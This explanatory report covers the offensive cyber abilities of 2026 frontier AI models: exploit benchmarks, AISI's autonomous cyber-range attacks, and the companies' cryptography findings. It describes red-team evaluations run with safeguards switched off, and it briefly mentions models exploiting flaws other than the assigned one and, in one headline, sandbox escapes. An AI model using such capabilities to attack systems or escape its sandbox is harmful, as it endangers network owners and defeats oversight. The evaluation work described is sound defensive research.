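# Offensive Cyber Capabilities of Frontier AI Models and the Prospect of Sudden Jumps in Cyber and Biology

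## What are offensive cyber capabilities, and what counts as a sudden jump?

Offensive cyber capabilities are the skills and tools for getting into a computer system without permission and then copying, altering or disabling what is there. Criminals and intelligence services use them, as do professional testers, whom companies pay to break in before anyone hostile does. Few people have ever had these skills at a high level. In 2026 the most advanced general-purpose AI models ("frontier" models) became able to build working attacks on their own. The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026 and chose not to release to the public. People have argued since then about how sudden the change was and whether a similar one could happen in biology.

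### An office network

An imaginary architecture firm has thirty staff and a network that links their laptops, a file server holding clients' drawings, and a small machine running the public website. The website's page for booking meetings has a mistake that lets a visitor reach a staff page by filling in one box in an unexpected way. This mistake is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that could let someone do something they should not be able to do. It may exist for years without causing harm. Someone who works out exactly what to type has an *exploit*, a working program or input that uses the flaw.

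The architects did not write the booking page. They bought it from a software company, as several thousand other firms did. As long as the software company does not know about the mistake, the flaw is a *zero-day*: the company has had zero days to repair it, and customers have no fix to install. Then the company learns of the flaw and publishes an update, with a notice that describes the problem. The architects' one computer person is on holiday until the end of the month. Until that person comes back and installs the update, the firm has an *N-day* on its hands, a flaw that is public and usually already patched but still open on machines that nobody has updated. (N is the number of days since the news came out.)

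After reaching the staff page, a thief who wants the drawings still has to find, say, a password that someone left in an old message, use it to log in to a laptop, discover that the laptop's owner has access to the file server, and copy the drawings out. The whole sequence, from first contact with the network to the goal, is the *attack chain*. Only the first step in this one depends on a software flaw, and the rest depend on carelessness and overly broad permissions.

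### Finding, exploiting and attacking

The story involves three abilities that public argument about AI tends to conflate. In a single sentence, Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview praised the model for both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes the two in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026).

Finding a flaw means reading the booking page's code, or probing the page from outside, and noticing a mistake. At that stage the flaw is only suspected, and someone has to check it. Building an exploit means turning the mistake into a working attack. Some exploits only crash a program, while the most serious let the attacker run any code they like on the machine. A working exploit also confirms that the flaw is real. For that reason, Epoch AI argues, a model that is good at building exploits raises fewer false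 alarms when it looks for flaws.

Carrying out a whole attack takes more than either. The attacker has to plan, keep track of what they have learned on several machines, and recover from dead ends. A model could be excellent at reading code and still lose track of the attack when moving from a laptop to a file server. A model that is poor at reading code could still carry out an attack, since a patient intruder can get far into a network with leaked passwords and without discovering a new vulnerability.

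### How testers measure these abilities

Capture-the-flag challenges are the simplest tests. Each is a self-contained hacking puzzle in which the solver must retrieve a string of characters hidden in a small system. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, keeps a collection in four grades, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". The puzzles are cheap to run and leave little doubt about who passed. But even the expert ones test single skills in isolation, as AISI acknowledges in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Solvers also know that the puzzle's designer left a way in, an assurance no real attacker has.

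In exploit benchmarks, testers give the model descriptions of known flaws in real software and ask for a working exploit for each. The standard for success varies a good deal, according to a catalogue compiled by Epoch AI. CyberGym, with 1,507 flaws, only requires the model to make the program crash. ExploitGym has 898 flaws and requires the model to get its own code to run, though with the standard protections switched off. ExploitBench leaves the protections on, covers only 41 flaws in V8 (the engine that runs web pages' programs in the Chrome browser), and gives up to sixteen points for partial progress. Scores on different benchmarks therefore can't be compared directly. None of these benchmarks tests whether a model can find a flaw, because the task includes a description of it.

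The highest achievable score on a benchmark can be below 100%. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its flaws permit a full exploit, so a model that scores 65% may have exploited every flaw it could. When the leading models all score close to the achievable maximum, the benchmark is *saturated*, meaning it no longer distinguishes between them.

A cyber range is a complete simulated network on which a full attack can run without harming anyone. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a corporate network. Its attack chain has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Testers count the steps a model completes, or the runs in which it reaches the end. The model starts with access to the network, no defenders are watching, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore would not say whether a model that succeeded there could attack a well-defended system.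 AISI has since run a model with its safeguards off on a harder range, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

The remaining option is to have the model search software in real use and count the flaws it finds. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) did this on a large scale, with Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other launch partners and more than 40 further organisations searching their own and open-source code. The flaws found this way are real, but the count rises with money and effort as well as skill. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the project, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on them. This problem matters more because, as of June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source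 code.

The number of attempts also changes the score. If a model succeeds on a single attempt with probability *p*, its chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that completes a task one time in ten therefore scores 10% on single attempts and about 81% when testers allow it sixteen. OpenAI reports results on its internal cyber ranges using sixteen attempts, while AISI averages over single runs. The sixteen-attempt figure is more relevant when nobody monitoring the target would notice failures, and the single-attempt figure is more relevant when a failure may set off an alarm that prevents another attempt.

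### What surrounds the model

A model by itself only produces text. The *harness* is the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. It runs the commands the model writes and feeds back the results. A better harness can raise a score without any change to the model, and so can a larger budget of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on its ranges, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

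*Safeguards*, by contrast, are the refusal training, filters and monitoring meant to stop misuse of a deployed model. With Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of Anthropic's top model, many questions about cybersecurity or biology go automatically to a less capable model if a filter flags them, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. Testers often switch safeguards off to find out what the model can do, so the resulting scores are a poor guide to what an ordinary subscriber would get.

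Filters and monitoring also depend on the developer, or someone it trusts, running the model. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an *open-weight* model, and so can try to remove its refusals. The developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

*Uplift* is the extra success a person has at a task with a model's help, compared with the same person without it. Suppose a teenager would reach the architects' drawings in one of fifty attempts alone and in ten of fifty with a chatbot. The uplift is 18 percentage points. For a professional intruder, the uplift might be close to zero, or the model might only save time. A range run in which the model works alone does not measure uplift. A model with modest results on its own may still greatly help a beginner who can do the parts it cannot.

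### The models, and why biology comes in

Most of the models in this debate are general-purpose. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber skills to its strength in coding and reasoning. The company offers its latest version for both cybersecurity and life-science research, and writes on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page that the model "could be used both for good and for harm". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, likewise has one assessment of biological and chemical capabilities and another of cyber capabilities. In both fields, helpful and harmful uses start from much the same knowledge. Anyone who wants to repair the booking page has to find the flaw first, and knowing how a virus spreads helps both a vaccine maker and someone planning an outbreak. In biology, though, the work also has to succeed in a laboratory.

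Anthropic's Mythos and Fable are two forms of the same underlying model, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. The pairing dates from June, when Anthropic decided its new guardrails made a public version safe enough, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). A September update kept this arrangement, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

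OpenAI's model names are easier to confuse, partly because "Sol" has changed meaning. GPT-5.5 was a recent release in May 2026, when Neowin reported on a variant for defenders of critical infrastructure. Sol was then the name of the strongest model in GPT-5.6, which OpenAI first showed to a small vetted group at the US government's request, according to *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access* (Mascellino, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Sol as the cheaper model for everyday work and Astra as the stronger one. Both went straight to ChatGPT subscribers and developers, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). OpenAI also trains separate models for security work and gives access to them by application. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) counts four in 2026.

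Kimi K3 is made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which promised on its *Kimi K3* page (2026) to publish the model's weights on 27 July. That day Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found seven providers already selling access to the model through one marketplace. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* notes that publishing the weights lets other organisations host and modify the model. The licence, however, requires larger businesses that sell the model as a service to have a separate agreement with Moonshot.

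| Model | Date in 2026 | Who could use it at release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Project Glasswing partners |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | General release, with fuller cyber access for verified security teams |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Fable: the public. Mythos: vetted partners |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Late June (preview) | A vetted few, with wider release planned within weeks |
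| Kimi K3 | 27 July (weights) | Anyone with the hardware to run it |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Fable: the public. Mythos: vetted partners |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Selected organisations, then paying ChatGPT customers and developers |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | Approved security customers |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Fable: the public. Mythos: vetted organisations |
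| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November | ChatGPT subscribers and developers |

### Two senses of "jump"

Some people use *capability jump* to mean a gain well above what the earlier trend predicted. To measure one, an analyst plots the scores of successive models against their release dates, fits a line, and calculates how far above it the new model scores. If the line rises by *b* points a month and the model scores *d* points above it, the model is *d*/*b* months ahead of the trend. Epoch AI used an index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead. Any such estimate depends on the choice of benchmarks and on where the line starts.

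Others mean that a model has crossed a practical threshold, meaning that within one generation, models go from almost never managing a task to usually managing it. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity marks a threshold of this kind, though OpenAI's summary defines it by what a model can do and sets no success rate. According to the *Safety overview* of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first model to get the rating, a model at this level can find zero-days and build new exploits for them against a wide range of well-defended targets without human direction, given suitable tools and access. A first success is a weaker threshold. For example, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, but it did so in only 3 of 10 attempts.

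A jump in one sense can happen without a jump in the other. Suppose the theft of the architects' drawings takes ten steps, each with the same chance of success and no second tries. If a developer's models went from 80% to 89% to 98% success per step, a chart of single steps would show a straight line. But the chance of completing the theft would rise from about 11% (0.8 to the tenth power) to 31% and then 82%. Conversely, a model may score 8% on a benchmark of very hard exploits, up from 1%, a year earlier than expected, and still be too unreliable for anyone to build an attack on.

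Forecasters care most about the trend, because a broken trend is a poor guide to next year, but developers mostly act on thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and requires such safeguards during development for a model that reaches "Critical". OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after determining that the model could reach that level, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It also initially limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers. OpenAI could take both steps without anyone showing that Astra was ahead of the trend.

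## How well do AI models find and exploit flaws in software?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and its security researchers published the results of about a month of testing the same day. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could, when a user asked, find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. The model had also found flaws in cryptography libraries, web applications, phone firmware and the software that cloud companies use to keep their customers' virtual machines apart. Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old.

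### Anthropic's findings of April 2026

The researchers put a program and its source code on a machine cut off from the internet, asked the model in a paragraph or so to find a vulnerability, and left it to work. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, they gave each copy of the model a different file to focus on, starting with the files the model had ranked most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important enough to pursue.

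About a thousand runs of Mythos Preview on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash the machine over a network. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the total is a fairer measure of the cost. In FFmpeg, a library that handles video for much of the internet, the model found a 16-year-old flaw that human reviewers and automated testing tools had all missed. That flaw was not very dangerous, and the researchers expected it to be hard to exploit. A 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, was far more serious because it let a stranger on the internet take complete control of a file server. Mythos Preview found and exploited it with no help after the first request. An outside company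 had already shown that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 could exploit the same flaw, but only with a person guiding it.

Several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, turned up flaws that an attacker could reach over a network, but the model could not exploit any of them. It did build nearly a dozen exploits that give full control to someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine. With web browsers, the model completed the early stages alone, and the researchers then worked with it to make the attacks more severe. The claim about "every major browser" therefore covers results that needed different amounts of human help.

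Outsiders could check little of this in April, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic would not describe those. Carlini and colleagues published hashes, short digital fingerprints of the unreleased reports, so that readers can later confirm the reports existed at the time. Their estimate of thousands of serious flaws is an extrapolation. Professional reviewers examined 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89% of them. But Anthropic first sends reviewers the reports it considers most severe, so the 198 may not be typical.

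The most quoted result compares how well two models exploited flaws in Firefox. Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, the part that runs web pages' programs, and Mozilla, which makes the browser, fixed them all in the next version. When the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to turn those flaws into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts. The 181 figure counts successful attempts, not different flaws, and the exploits worked against the engine running on its own, without the rest of the browser. Even so, Mythos Preview routinely did what Opus 4.6 had almost never managed under the same conditions.

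The model also wrote exploits for more than half of 40 patched Linux flaws that it had picked from a list of 100. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it in the evening for a way to take over a program remotely and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. That anecdote suggests the model can help beginners a great deal, but nobody measured what the engineers could have done without it.

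### Two benchmarks for exploits

By April the older tests had become too easy. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert capture-the-flag puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. Two harder academic benchmarks followed in May, and Anthropic helped run its models on both. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) is Anthropic's account of the results.

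*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is the larger of the two. It draws its 898 flaws from ordinary programs (520), Chrome's V8 engine (185) and the Linux kernel (193). For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw, but not the patch. It has two hours and one attempt to retrieve a secret that only someone running unauthorised code could reach. A second AI model then reads the record of the run and rejects the exploit if it relied on a different flaw.

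Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120, GPT-5.4 on 54 and Opus 4.6 on 15. No other model exceeded 12. Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 depends heavily on the second condition. If retrieving the secret by any route is enough, the totals are 226 for Mythos Preview and 210 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 did better on the Linux kernel, with 22 successes against Mythos Preview's 12. Wang and colleagues regard kernel exploits as an especially strong sign of advanced ability.

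There are small reasons for caution about the 157, but they come nowhere near explaining the gap between 15 and 157. Cheng and colleagues write that every model received identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues note that Mythos Preview had an additional file of instructions. A Claude model was also the only judge of the Mythos Preview runs. In a check against human experts, that judge was right in 56 of 58 cases, and both times it was wrong, it accepted an exploit that had used the wrong flaw.

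Switching the standard defences back on makes a much larger difference. Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with protections such as randomised memory layout, which makes it hard for an attacker to predict where anything is. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21, and GPT-5.4's from 54 to 3. The weaker models' fell to zero. The defences stopped most of the exploits, but a smaller share of the strongest model's.

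Given six hours per flaw, Opus 4.6 achieved nearly all its successes in the first thirty minutes, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes at the end. Claude Opus 4.7, though newer than Opus 4.6, succeeded on only 7 flaws, partly because it often decided early that a flaw was not exploitable and stopped. All these runs had the usual misuse filters turned off. With OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any flaw.

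Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, object that most tests either count a crash as success or award nothing short of full control. Each of their benchmark's sixteen points stands for one capability on the way to an exploit, and the capabilities fall into five levels:

- reaching the faulty code
- setting off the flaw
- gaining some control inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area of memory meant to contain the damage
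- getting out of the sandbox
- taking over the program, ending with the ability to run any code

Software, not an AI judge, awards each capability by checking what the exploit does. The model gets a description and the patch. With V8's defences on, these flaws are hard for humans to exploit too. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for one of them against the deployed version of V8, even though the flaw is public.

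In May, the eight publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested could usually reach the faulty code and often caused a crash, but they rarely got further. Mythos Preview reached the top level on 18 of the 41 flaws in the main test, and on 21 when Cheng and colleagues added runs in which the test software prompted the model to keep going or to finish. GPT-5.5 reached the top level on two, and only with OpenAI's own harness. The average scores are closer, at 9.90 out of 16 for Mythos Preview and 5.51 for GPT-5.5, as The Decoder reported, because attempts that fall short of the top level still earn points for the lower ones.

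All 41 flaws were public, so a model might have read about the solutions in training, but that is unlikely to explain everything Mythos Preview did. The published exploits for one flaw from 2023 worked only some of the time, and the model built one that worked almost every time. Lee had once privately discussed the plan it used with someone who had written a published exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complicated.

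### Scores since the summer

OpenAI's models overtook Mythos Preview within months. The table combines the May results with those in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page from September. The ExploitBench column gives the average share of the ladder that each model climbed, assuming OpenAI scored the ladder the same way as the benchmark's leaderboard.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
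| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34% | 13.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 62% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 28.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 30.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% |

The ExploitGym figures are not strictly comparable because the May runs stopped after two hours, while OpenAI gave Astra and Sol no time limit. OpenAI says both models work fast enough for this to matter little. Only 60–70% of the flaws are thought to permit a full exploit, so Astra's 42.4% amounts to about 61–71% of those that do.

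A perfect score on ExploitBench again raised the question of whether the model had memorised answers, so OpenAI built a newer version with 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra got its own code to run in 39% of attempts. Sol managed 5.5%, or 11.5% when OpenAI relaxed the limit on the number of steps. The fall from 100% to 39% can't all be attributed to memorised answers, because the newer test also includes attacks on complete releases of Chrome, and some of its flaws may not permit full control at all. Astra still does better than Sol, and the gap between them is wider on these flaws, which neither is likely to have read about.

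During this test Astra also found and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) that nobody had pointed out to it. Such discoveries are the best answer to the worry that a model is relying on memory, and there are now several of them. In expert assessments with safeguards off, Astra found new flaws in a well-defended browser and built an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside testing company Irregular, describes a flaw the model discovered on an up-to-date mobile device that let an app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them.

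In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) presented five attacks that an unreleased research model had built. They include taking over Chrome after a single click, getting past Android's lock screen, and running code remotely on a Linux machine with no action by its user. In April, Mythos Preview had failed to exploit any of the Linux kernel flaws it could reach over a network, although the two Linux results may concern different parts of the system.

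### Finding flaws

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Most of it consists of reports, collected by Epoch AI, from companies that used Mythos Preview on their own software. Mozilla judged the model as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in less than three weeks. Palo Alto Networks and Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, both noticed that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. This helped them decide which minor flaws to repair.

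These companies know their software well and had every reason to look closely, but none of the reports compares Mythos Preview with an older model given the same code and budget. The public statistics also don't separate the effect of better models from that of higher spending. By Epoch AI's count, the number of serious flaws software makers recorded each month had reached about five times its earlier record by July, but spending on the search also rose steeply in that period.

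Older models were already good at finding flaws. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox flaws found with Opus 4.6, and all of them were genuine. A month before launching Mythos Preview, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

Tests on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, provide similar evidence. Few programs have had more security reviews, and its maintainers had reportedly already run several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than the earlier tools. Epoch AI infers that those tools had already found nearly everything Mythos Preview would have. That is plausible, but nobody knows how many flaws remain in curl, so it is unclear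 whether Mythos Preview found little because few were left or because it missed many, as the earlier tools had. Curl is also a single, unusually clean program, and the results could be very different for a company with millions of lines of unreviewed code.

AISLE, a security startup, reported that even some small open models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. If such models are also capable enough to find those flaws, the discoveries depended less on Mythos Preview than on the money and method behind the search.

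Recognising a flaw in a selected piece of code is much easier than finding it in a whole program. Suppose a program has 1,000 files, one of which contains a serious flaw. A small model spots the flaw nine times in ten when given the right file, but also wrongly flags one clean file in twenty. The model will look impressive if it is tested only on the flawed file. Run over the whole program, it will produce about fifty false alarms for the one real flaw, and someone will have to check them all. A list of flaws that a model has recognised is therefore weak evidence of how well it can search a whole program, unless the list comes with a false-alarm rate on clean code.

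Part of AISLE's argument still holds. Anthropic itself had each copy of Mythos Preview focus on one file, so dividing a program into pieces is a normal part of the search, and a harness can do the same for a small model. False alarms are also less of a problem for memory errors, which made up most of the finds Anthropic showcased, because a standard tool can automatically confirm that such an error occurs. But the model must first produce an input that triggers the error, which takes more than recognizing the flaw.

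*Will It Mythos?* (2026), a benchmark on the blog *I've done some things*, tries to measure the difference using nine flaws that Mythos Preview had found, each in the code as it was before the repair. Its author, a developer, was sceptical of Anthropic's reasons for withholding the model. Several models could identify all nine flaws when told where to look and what to look for, which supports AISLE's claim about recognition. The benchmark then tests whether models can find the same flaws with no hint. Nine is a small number, and the author kept only flaws that Claude Opus could understand when pointed at them, so the set may leave out the hardest ones.

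The closest thing to an equal-effort comparison is an internal Anthropic test described by Carlini and colleagues. Anthropic ran Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash each model could cause, from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (complete control). Opus 4.6 caused between 150 and 275 crashes, depending on whether the published counts for the two lowest grades overlap, and only one reached grade 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest grades, roughly two to four times as many, and achieved complete control of ten programs. Mythos Preview may have worked longer per run, so the effort was not necessarily equal. But the results fit Epoch AI's view that the model improved on its predecessors more in exploiting flaws than in finding them.

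In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview used a different flaw from the one in the task in 69 of its 226 break-ins, and GPT-5.5 did so in 90 of its 210, although the test was not designed to measure this. Usually the model had come across a more useful flaw nearby. Occasionally it gave up on the assigned flaw and searched the program for another. The models may have recalled some old flaws rather than discovered them, but the researchers saw enough cases to conclude that both models could find flaws themselves.

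Smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, offer another test in which the model has to find the flaw first. Cheng and colleagues used twelve contracts that thieves had robbed since January 2026, too recently for the thefts to be in any model's training data. With up to eight attempts at each, Mythos Preview exploited all twelve in simulation and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. Most of that gap comes from contracts that the other models failed to exploit, so a few that held large sums decide the ranking. The search was also easier than it is in practice, because every contract had a flaw that a thief had already found. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in November that Anthropic had measured a further improvement in how well its newest model finds flaws.

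### Weaknesses in cryptography

The flaws that Mythos Preview found in cryptography libraries in April were programming mistakes in implementations of sound mathematics, so the maintainers could fix them by repairing the code. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, announced on 5 December 2026, disclosed that each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Updating one program doesn't fix a weak algorithm, because everyone who relies on it has to switch to a different one, which can take years.

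The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms, are withholding their methods, and have restricted access to the findings. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies still moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

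Without the details, outsiders cannot tell how serious this is. Cryptographers call it a weakness when an attack takes less work than an algorithm's designers intended, even if no computer could do the remaining work. An attack that cut the work from 2^128 steps to 2^110 would be about 260,000 times faster but still useless in practice. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, although the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, according to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

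The best public confirmation comes from Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed. The agency said the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). It saw no immediate threat. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the post-quantum standards.

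According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), The New York Times reported that the same agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement announced no pause. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She said nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, and Anthropic and OpenAI had in fact made theirs separately.

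## Can an AI model attack a whole network on its own?

An exploit usually gives an intruder access to only one machine, with most of the attack chain still to complete. Testers use cyber ranges to find out whether a model can complete the whole chain.

Most of the public results come from AISI. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a speaker said the institute skipped the graded questionnaires common in 2023 and started with automated hacking puzzles, partly because it often had little time with a model before release. It added ranges later because the puzzles test only single skills.

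### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step range, simulates a small company with weak defences. The attacker has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, and AISI planted a route to it. The steps fall into nine milestones, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They include scouting the network, stealing login details, moving between machines and taking a program apart to learn how it works.

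AISI has tested models as old as GPT-4o on the range, and none finished it before April 2026. The best model before then, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps, but an intruder who stalls halfway along the chain does not get the data.

AISI limited each attempt by tokens rather than spending, allowing the oldest models 10 million and later ones up to 100 million. The smaller limit probably made little difference to the old models' results. AISI explains that, until recently, many models stopped making progress early in a run because they lost track of where they were or could not recover from a failure, so with a larger token budget they mostly just used more tokens before failing. This began to change in November 2025. Working with Irregular, AISI found that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

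Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and completed the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access to them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts according to gentic.news, and in 3 according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, which covers a later round of tests. This small difference matters less than a second company reaching about the same level with a model on general sale. According to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI took the result as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

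Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the failure didn't show how well it could handle industrial machinery. In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. That version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, becoming the first model to complete both ranges, as reported in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

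The rise from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If both versions had the same 45% success rate, their results over ten attempts each would differ by three or more about one time in four. The Cooling Tower completions are harder to explain by luck, since the earlier version had never got past the office computers.

### Zero Energy

In April, AISI wrote that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the strongest models. It then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security architecture.

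The network has three separately administered parts, one each for corporate work, managing the systems, and research. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators' most sensitive work, signed or encrypted traffic between machines, and endpoint protection (software that looks for malicious activity on each machine) that runs automatically.

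AISI also planted no route through the network. The designers of The Last Ones knew there was a way to the database because they had built one in. AISI used Zero Energy to test whether a model could find a route through a network that experts had reviewed in order to close such routes, according to the abstract of its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Each model started on a machine with standard security-testing tools and a connection to the network, but no login details for it. The testers told each model to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part and gave it no other guidance.

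On 1 December 2026 the institute published the results in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Sol's failures are less conclusive than the successes, because AISI thinks the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row do not prove that it never fails, but a model that succeeded only three times in four would produce such a streak about 3% of the time.

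Headlines focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. A typical run took about three times as long and cost over three times as much. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months AISI had needed to build the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares breaking into a network with building one. The results don't include a human team's time on Zero Energy, so they don't show how the models compare with professional intruders. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for a lot longer, according to Constantin.

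A larger token budget probably doesn't explain the success. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million AISI allowed per attempt on The Last Ones in April. In that test, Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and could use up to a billion tokens in total, or as much as 330 million per completed attack. Models differ in how much they accomplish per token, but the newer model was evidently more reliable on a harder network without a larger allowance.

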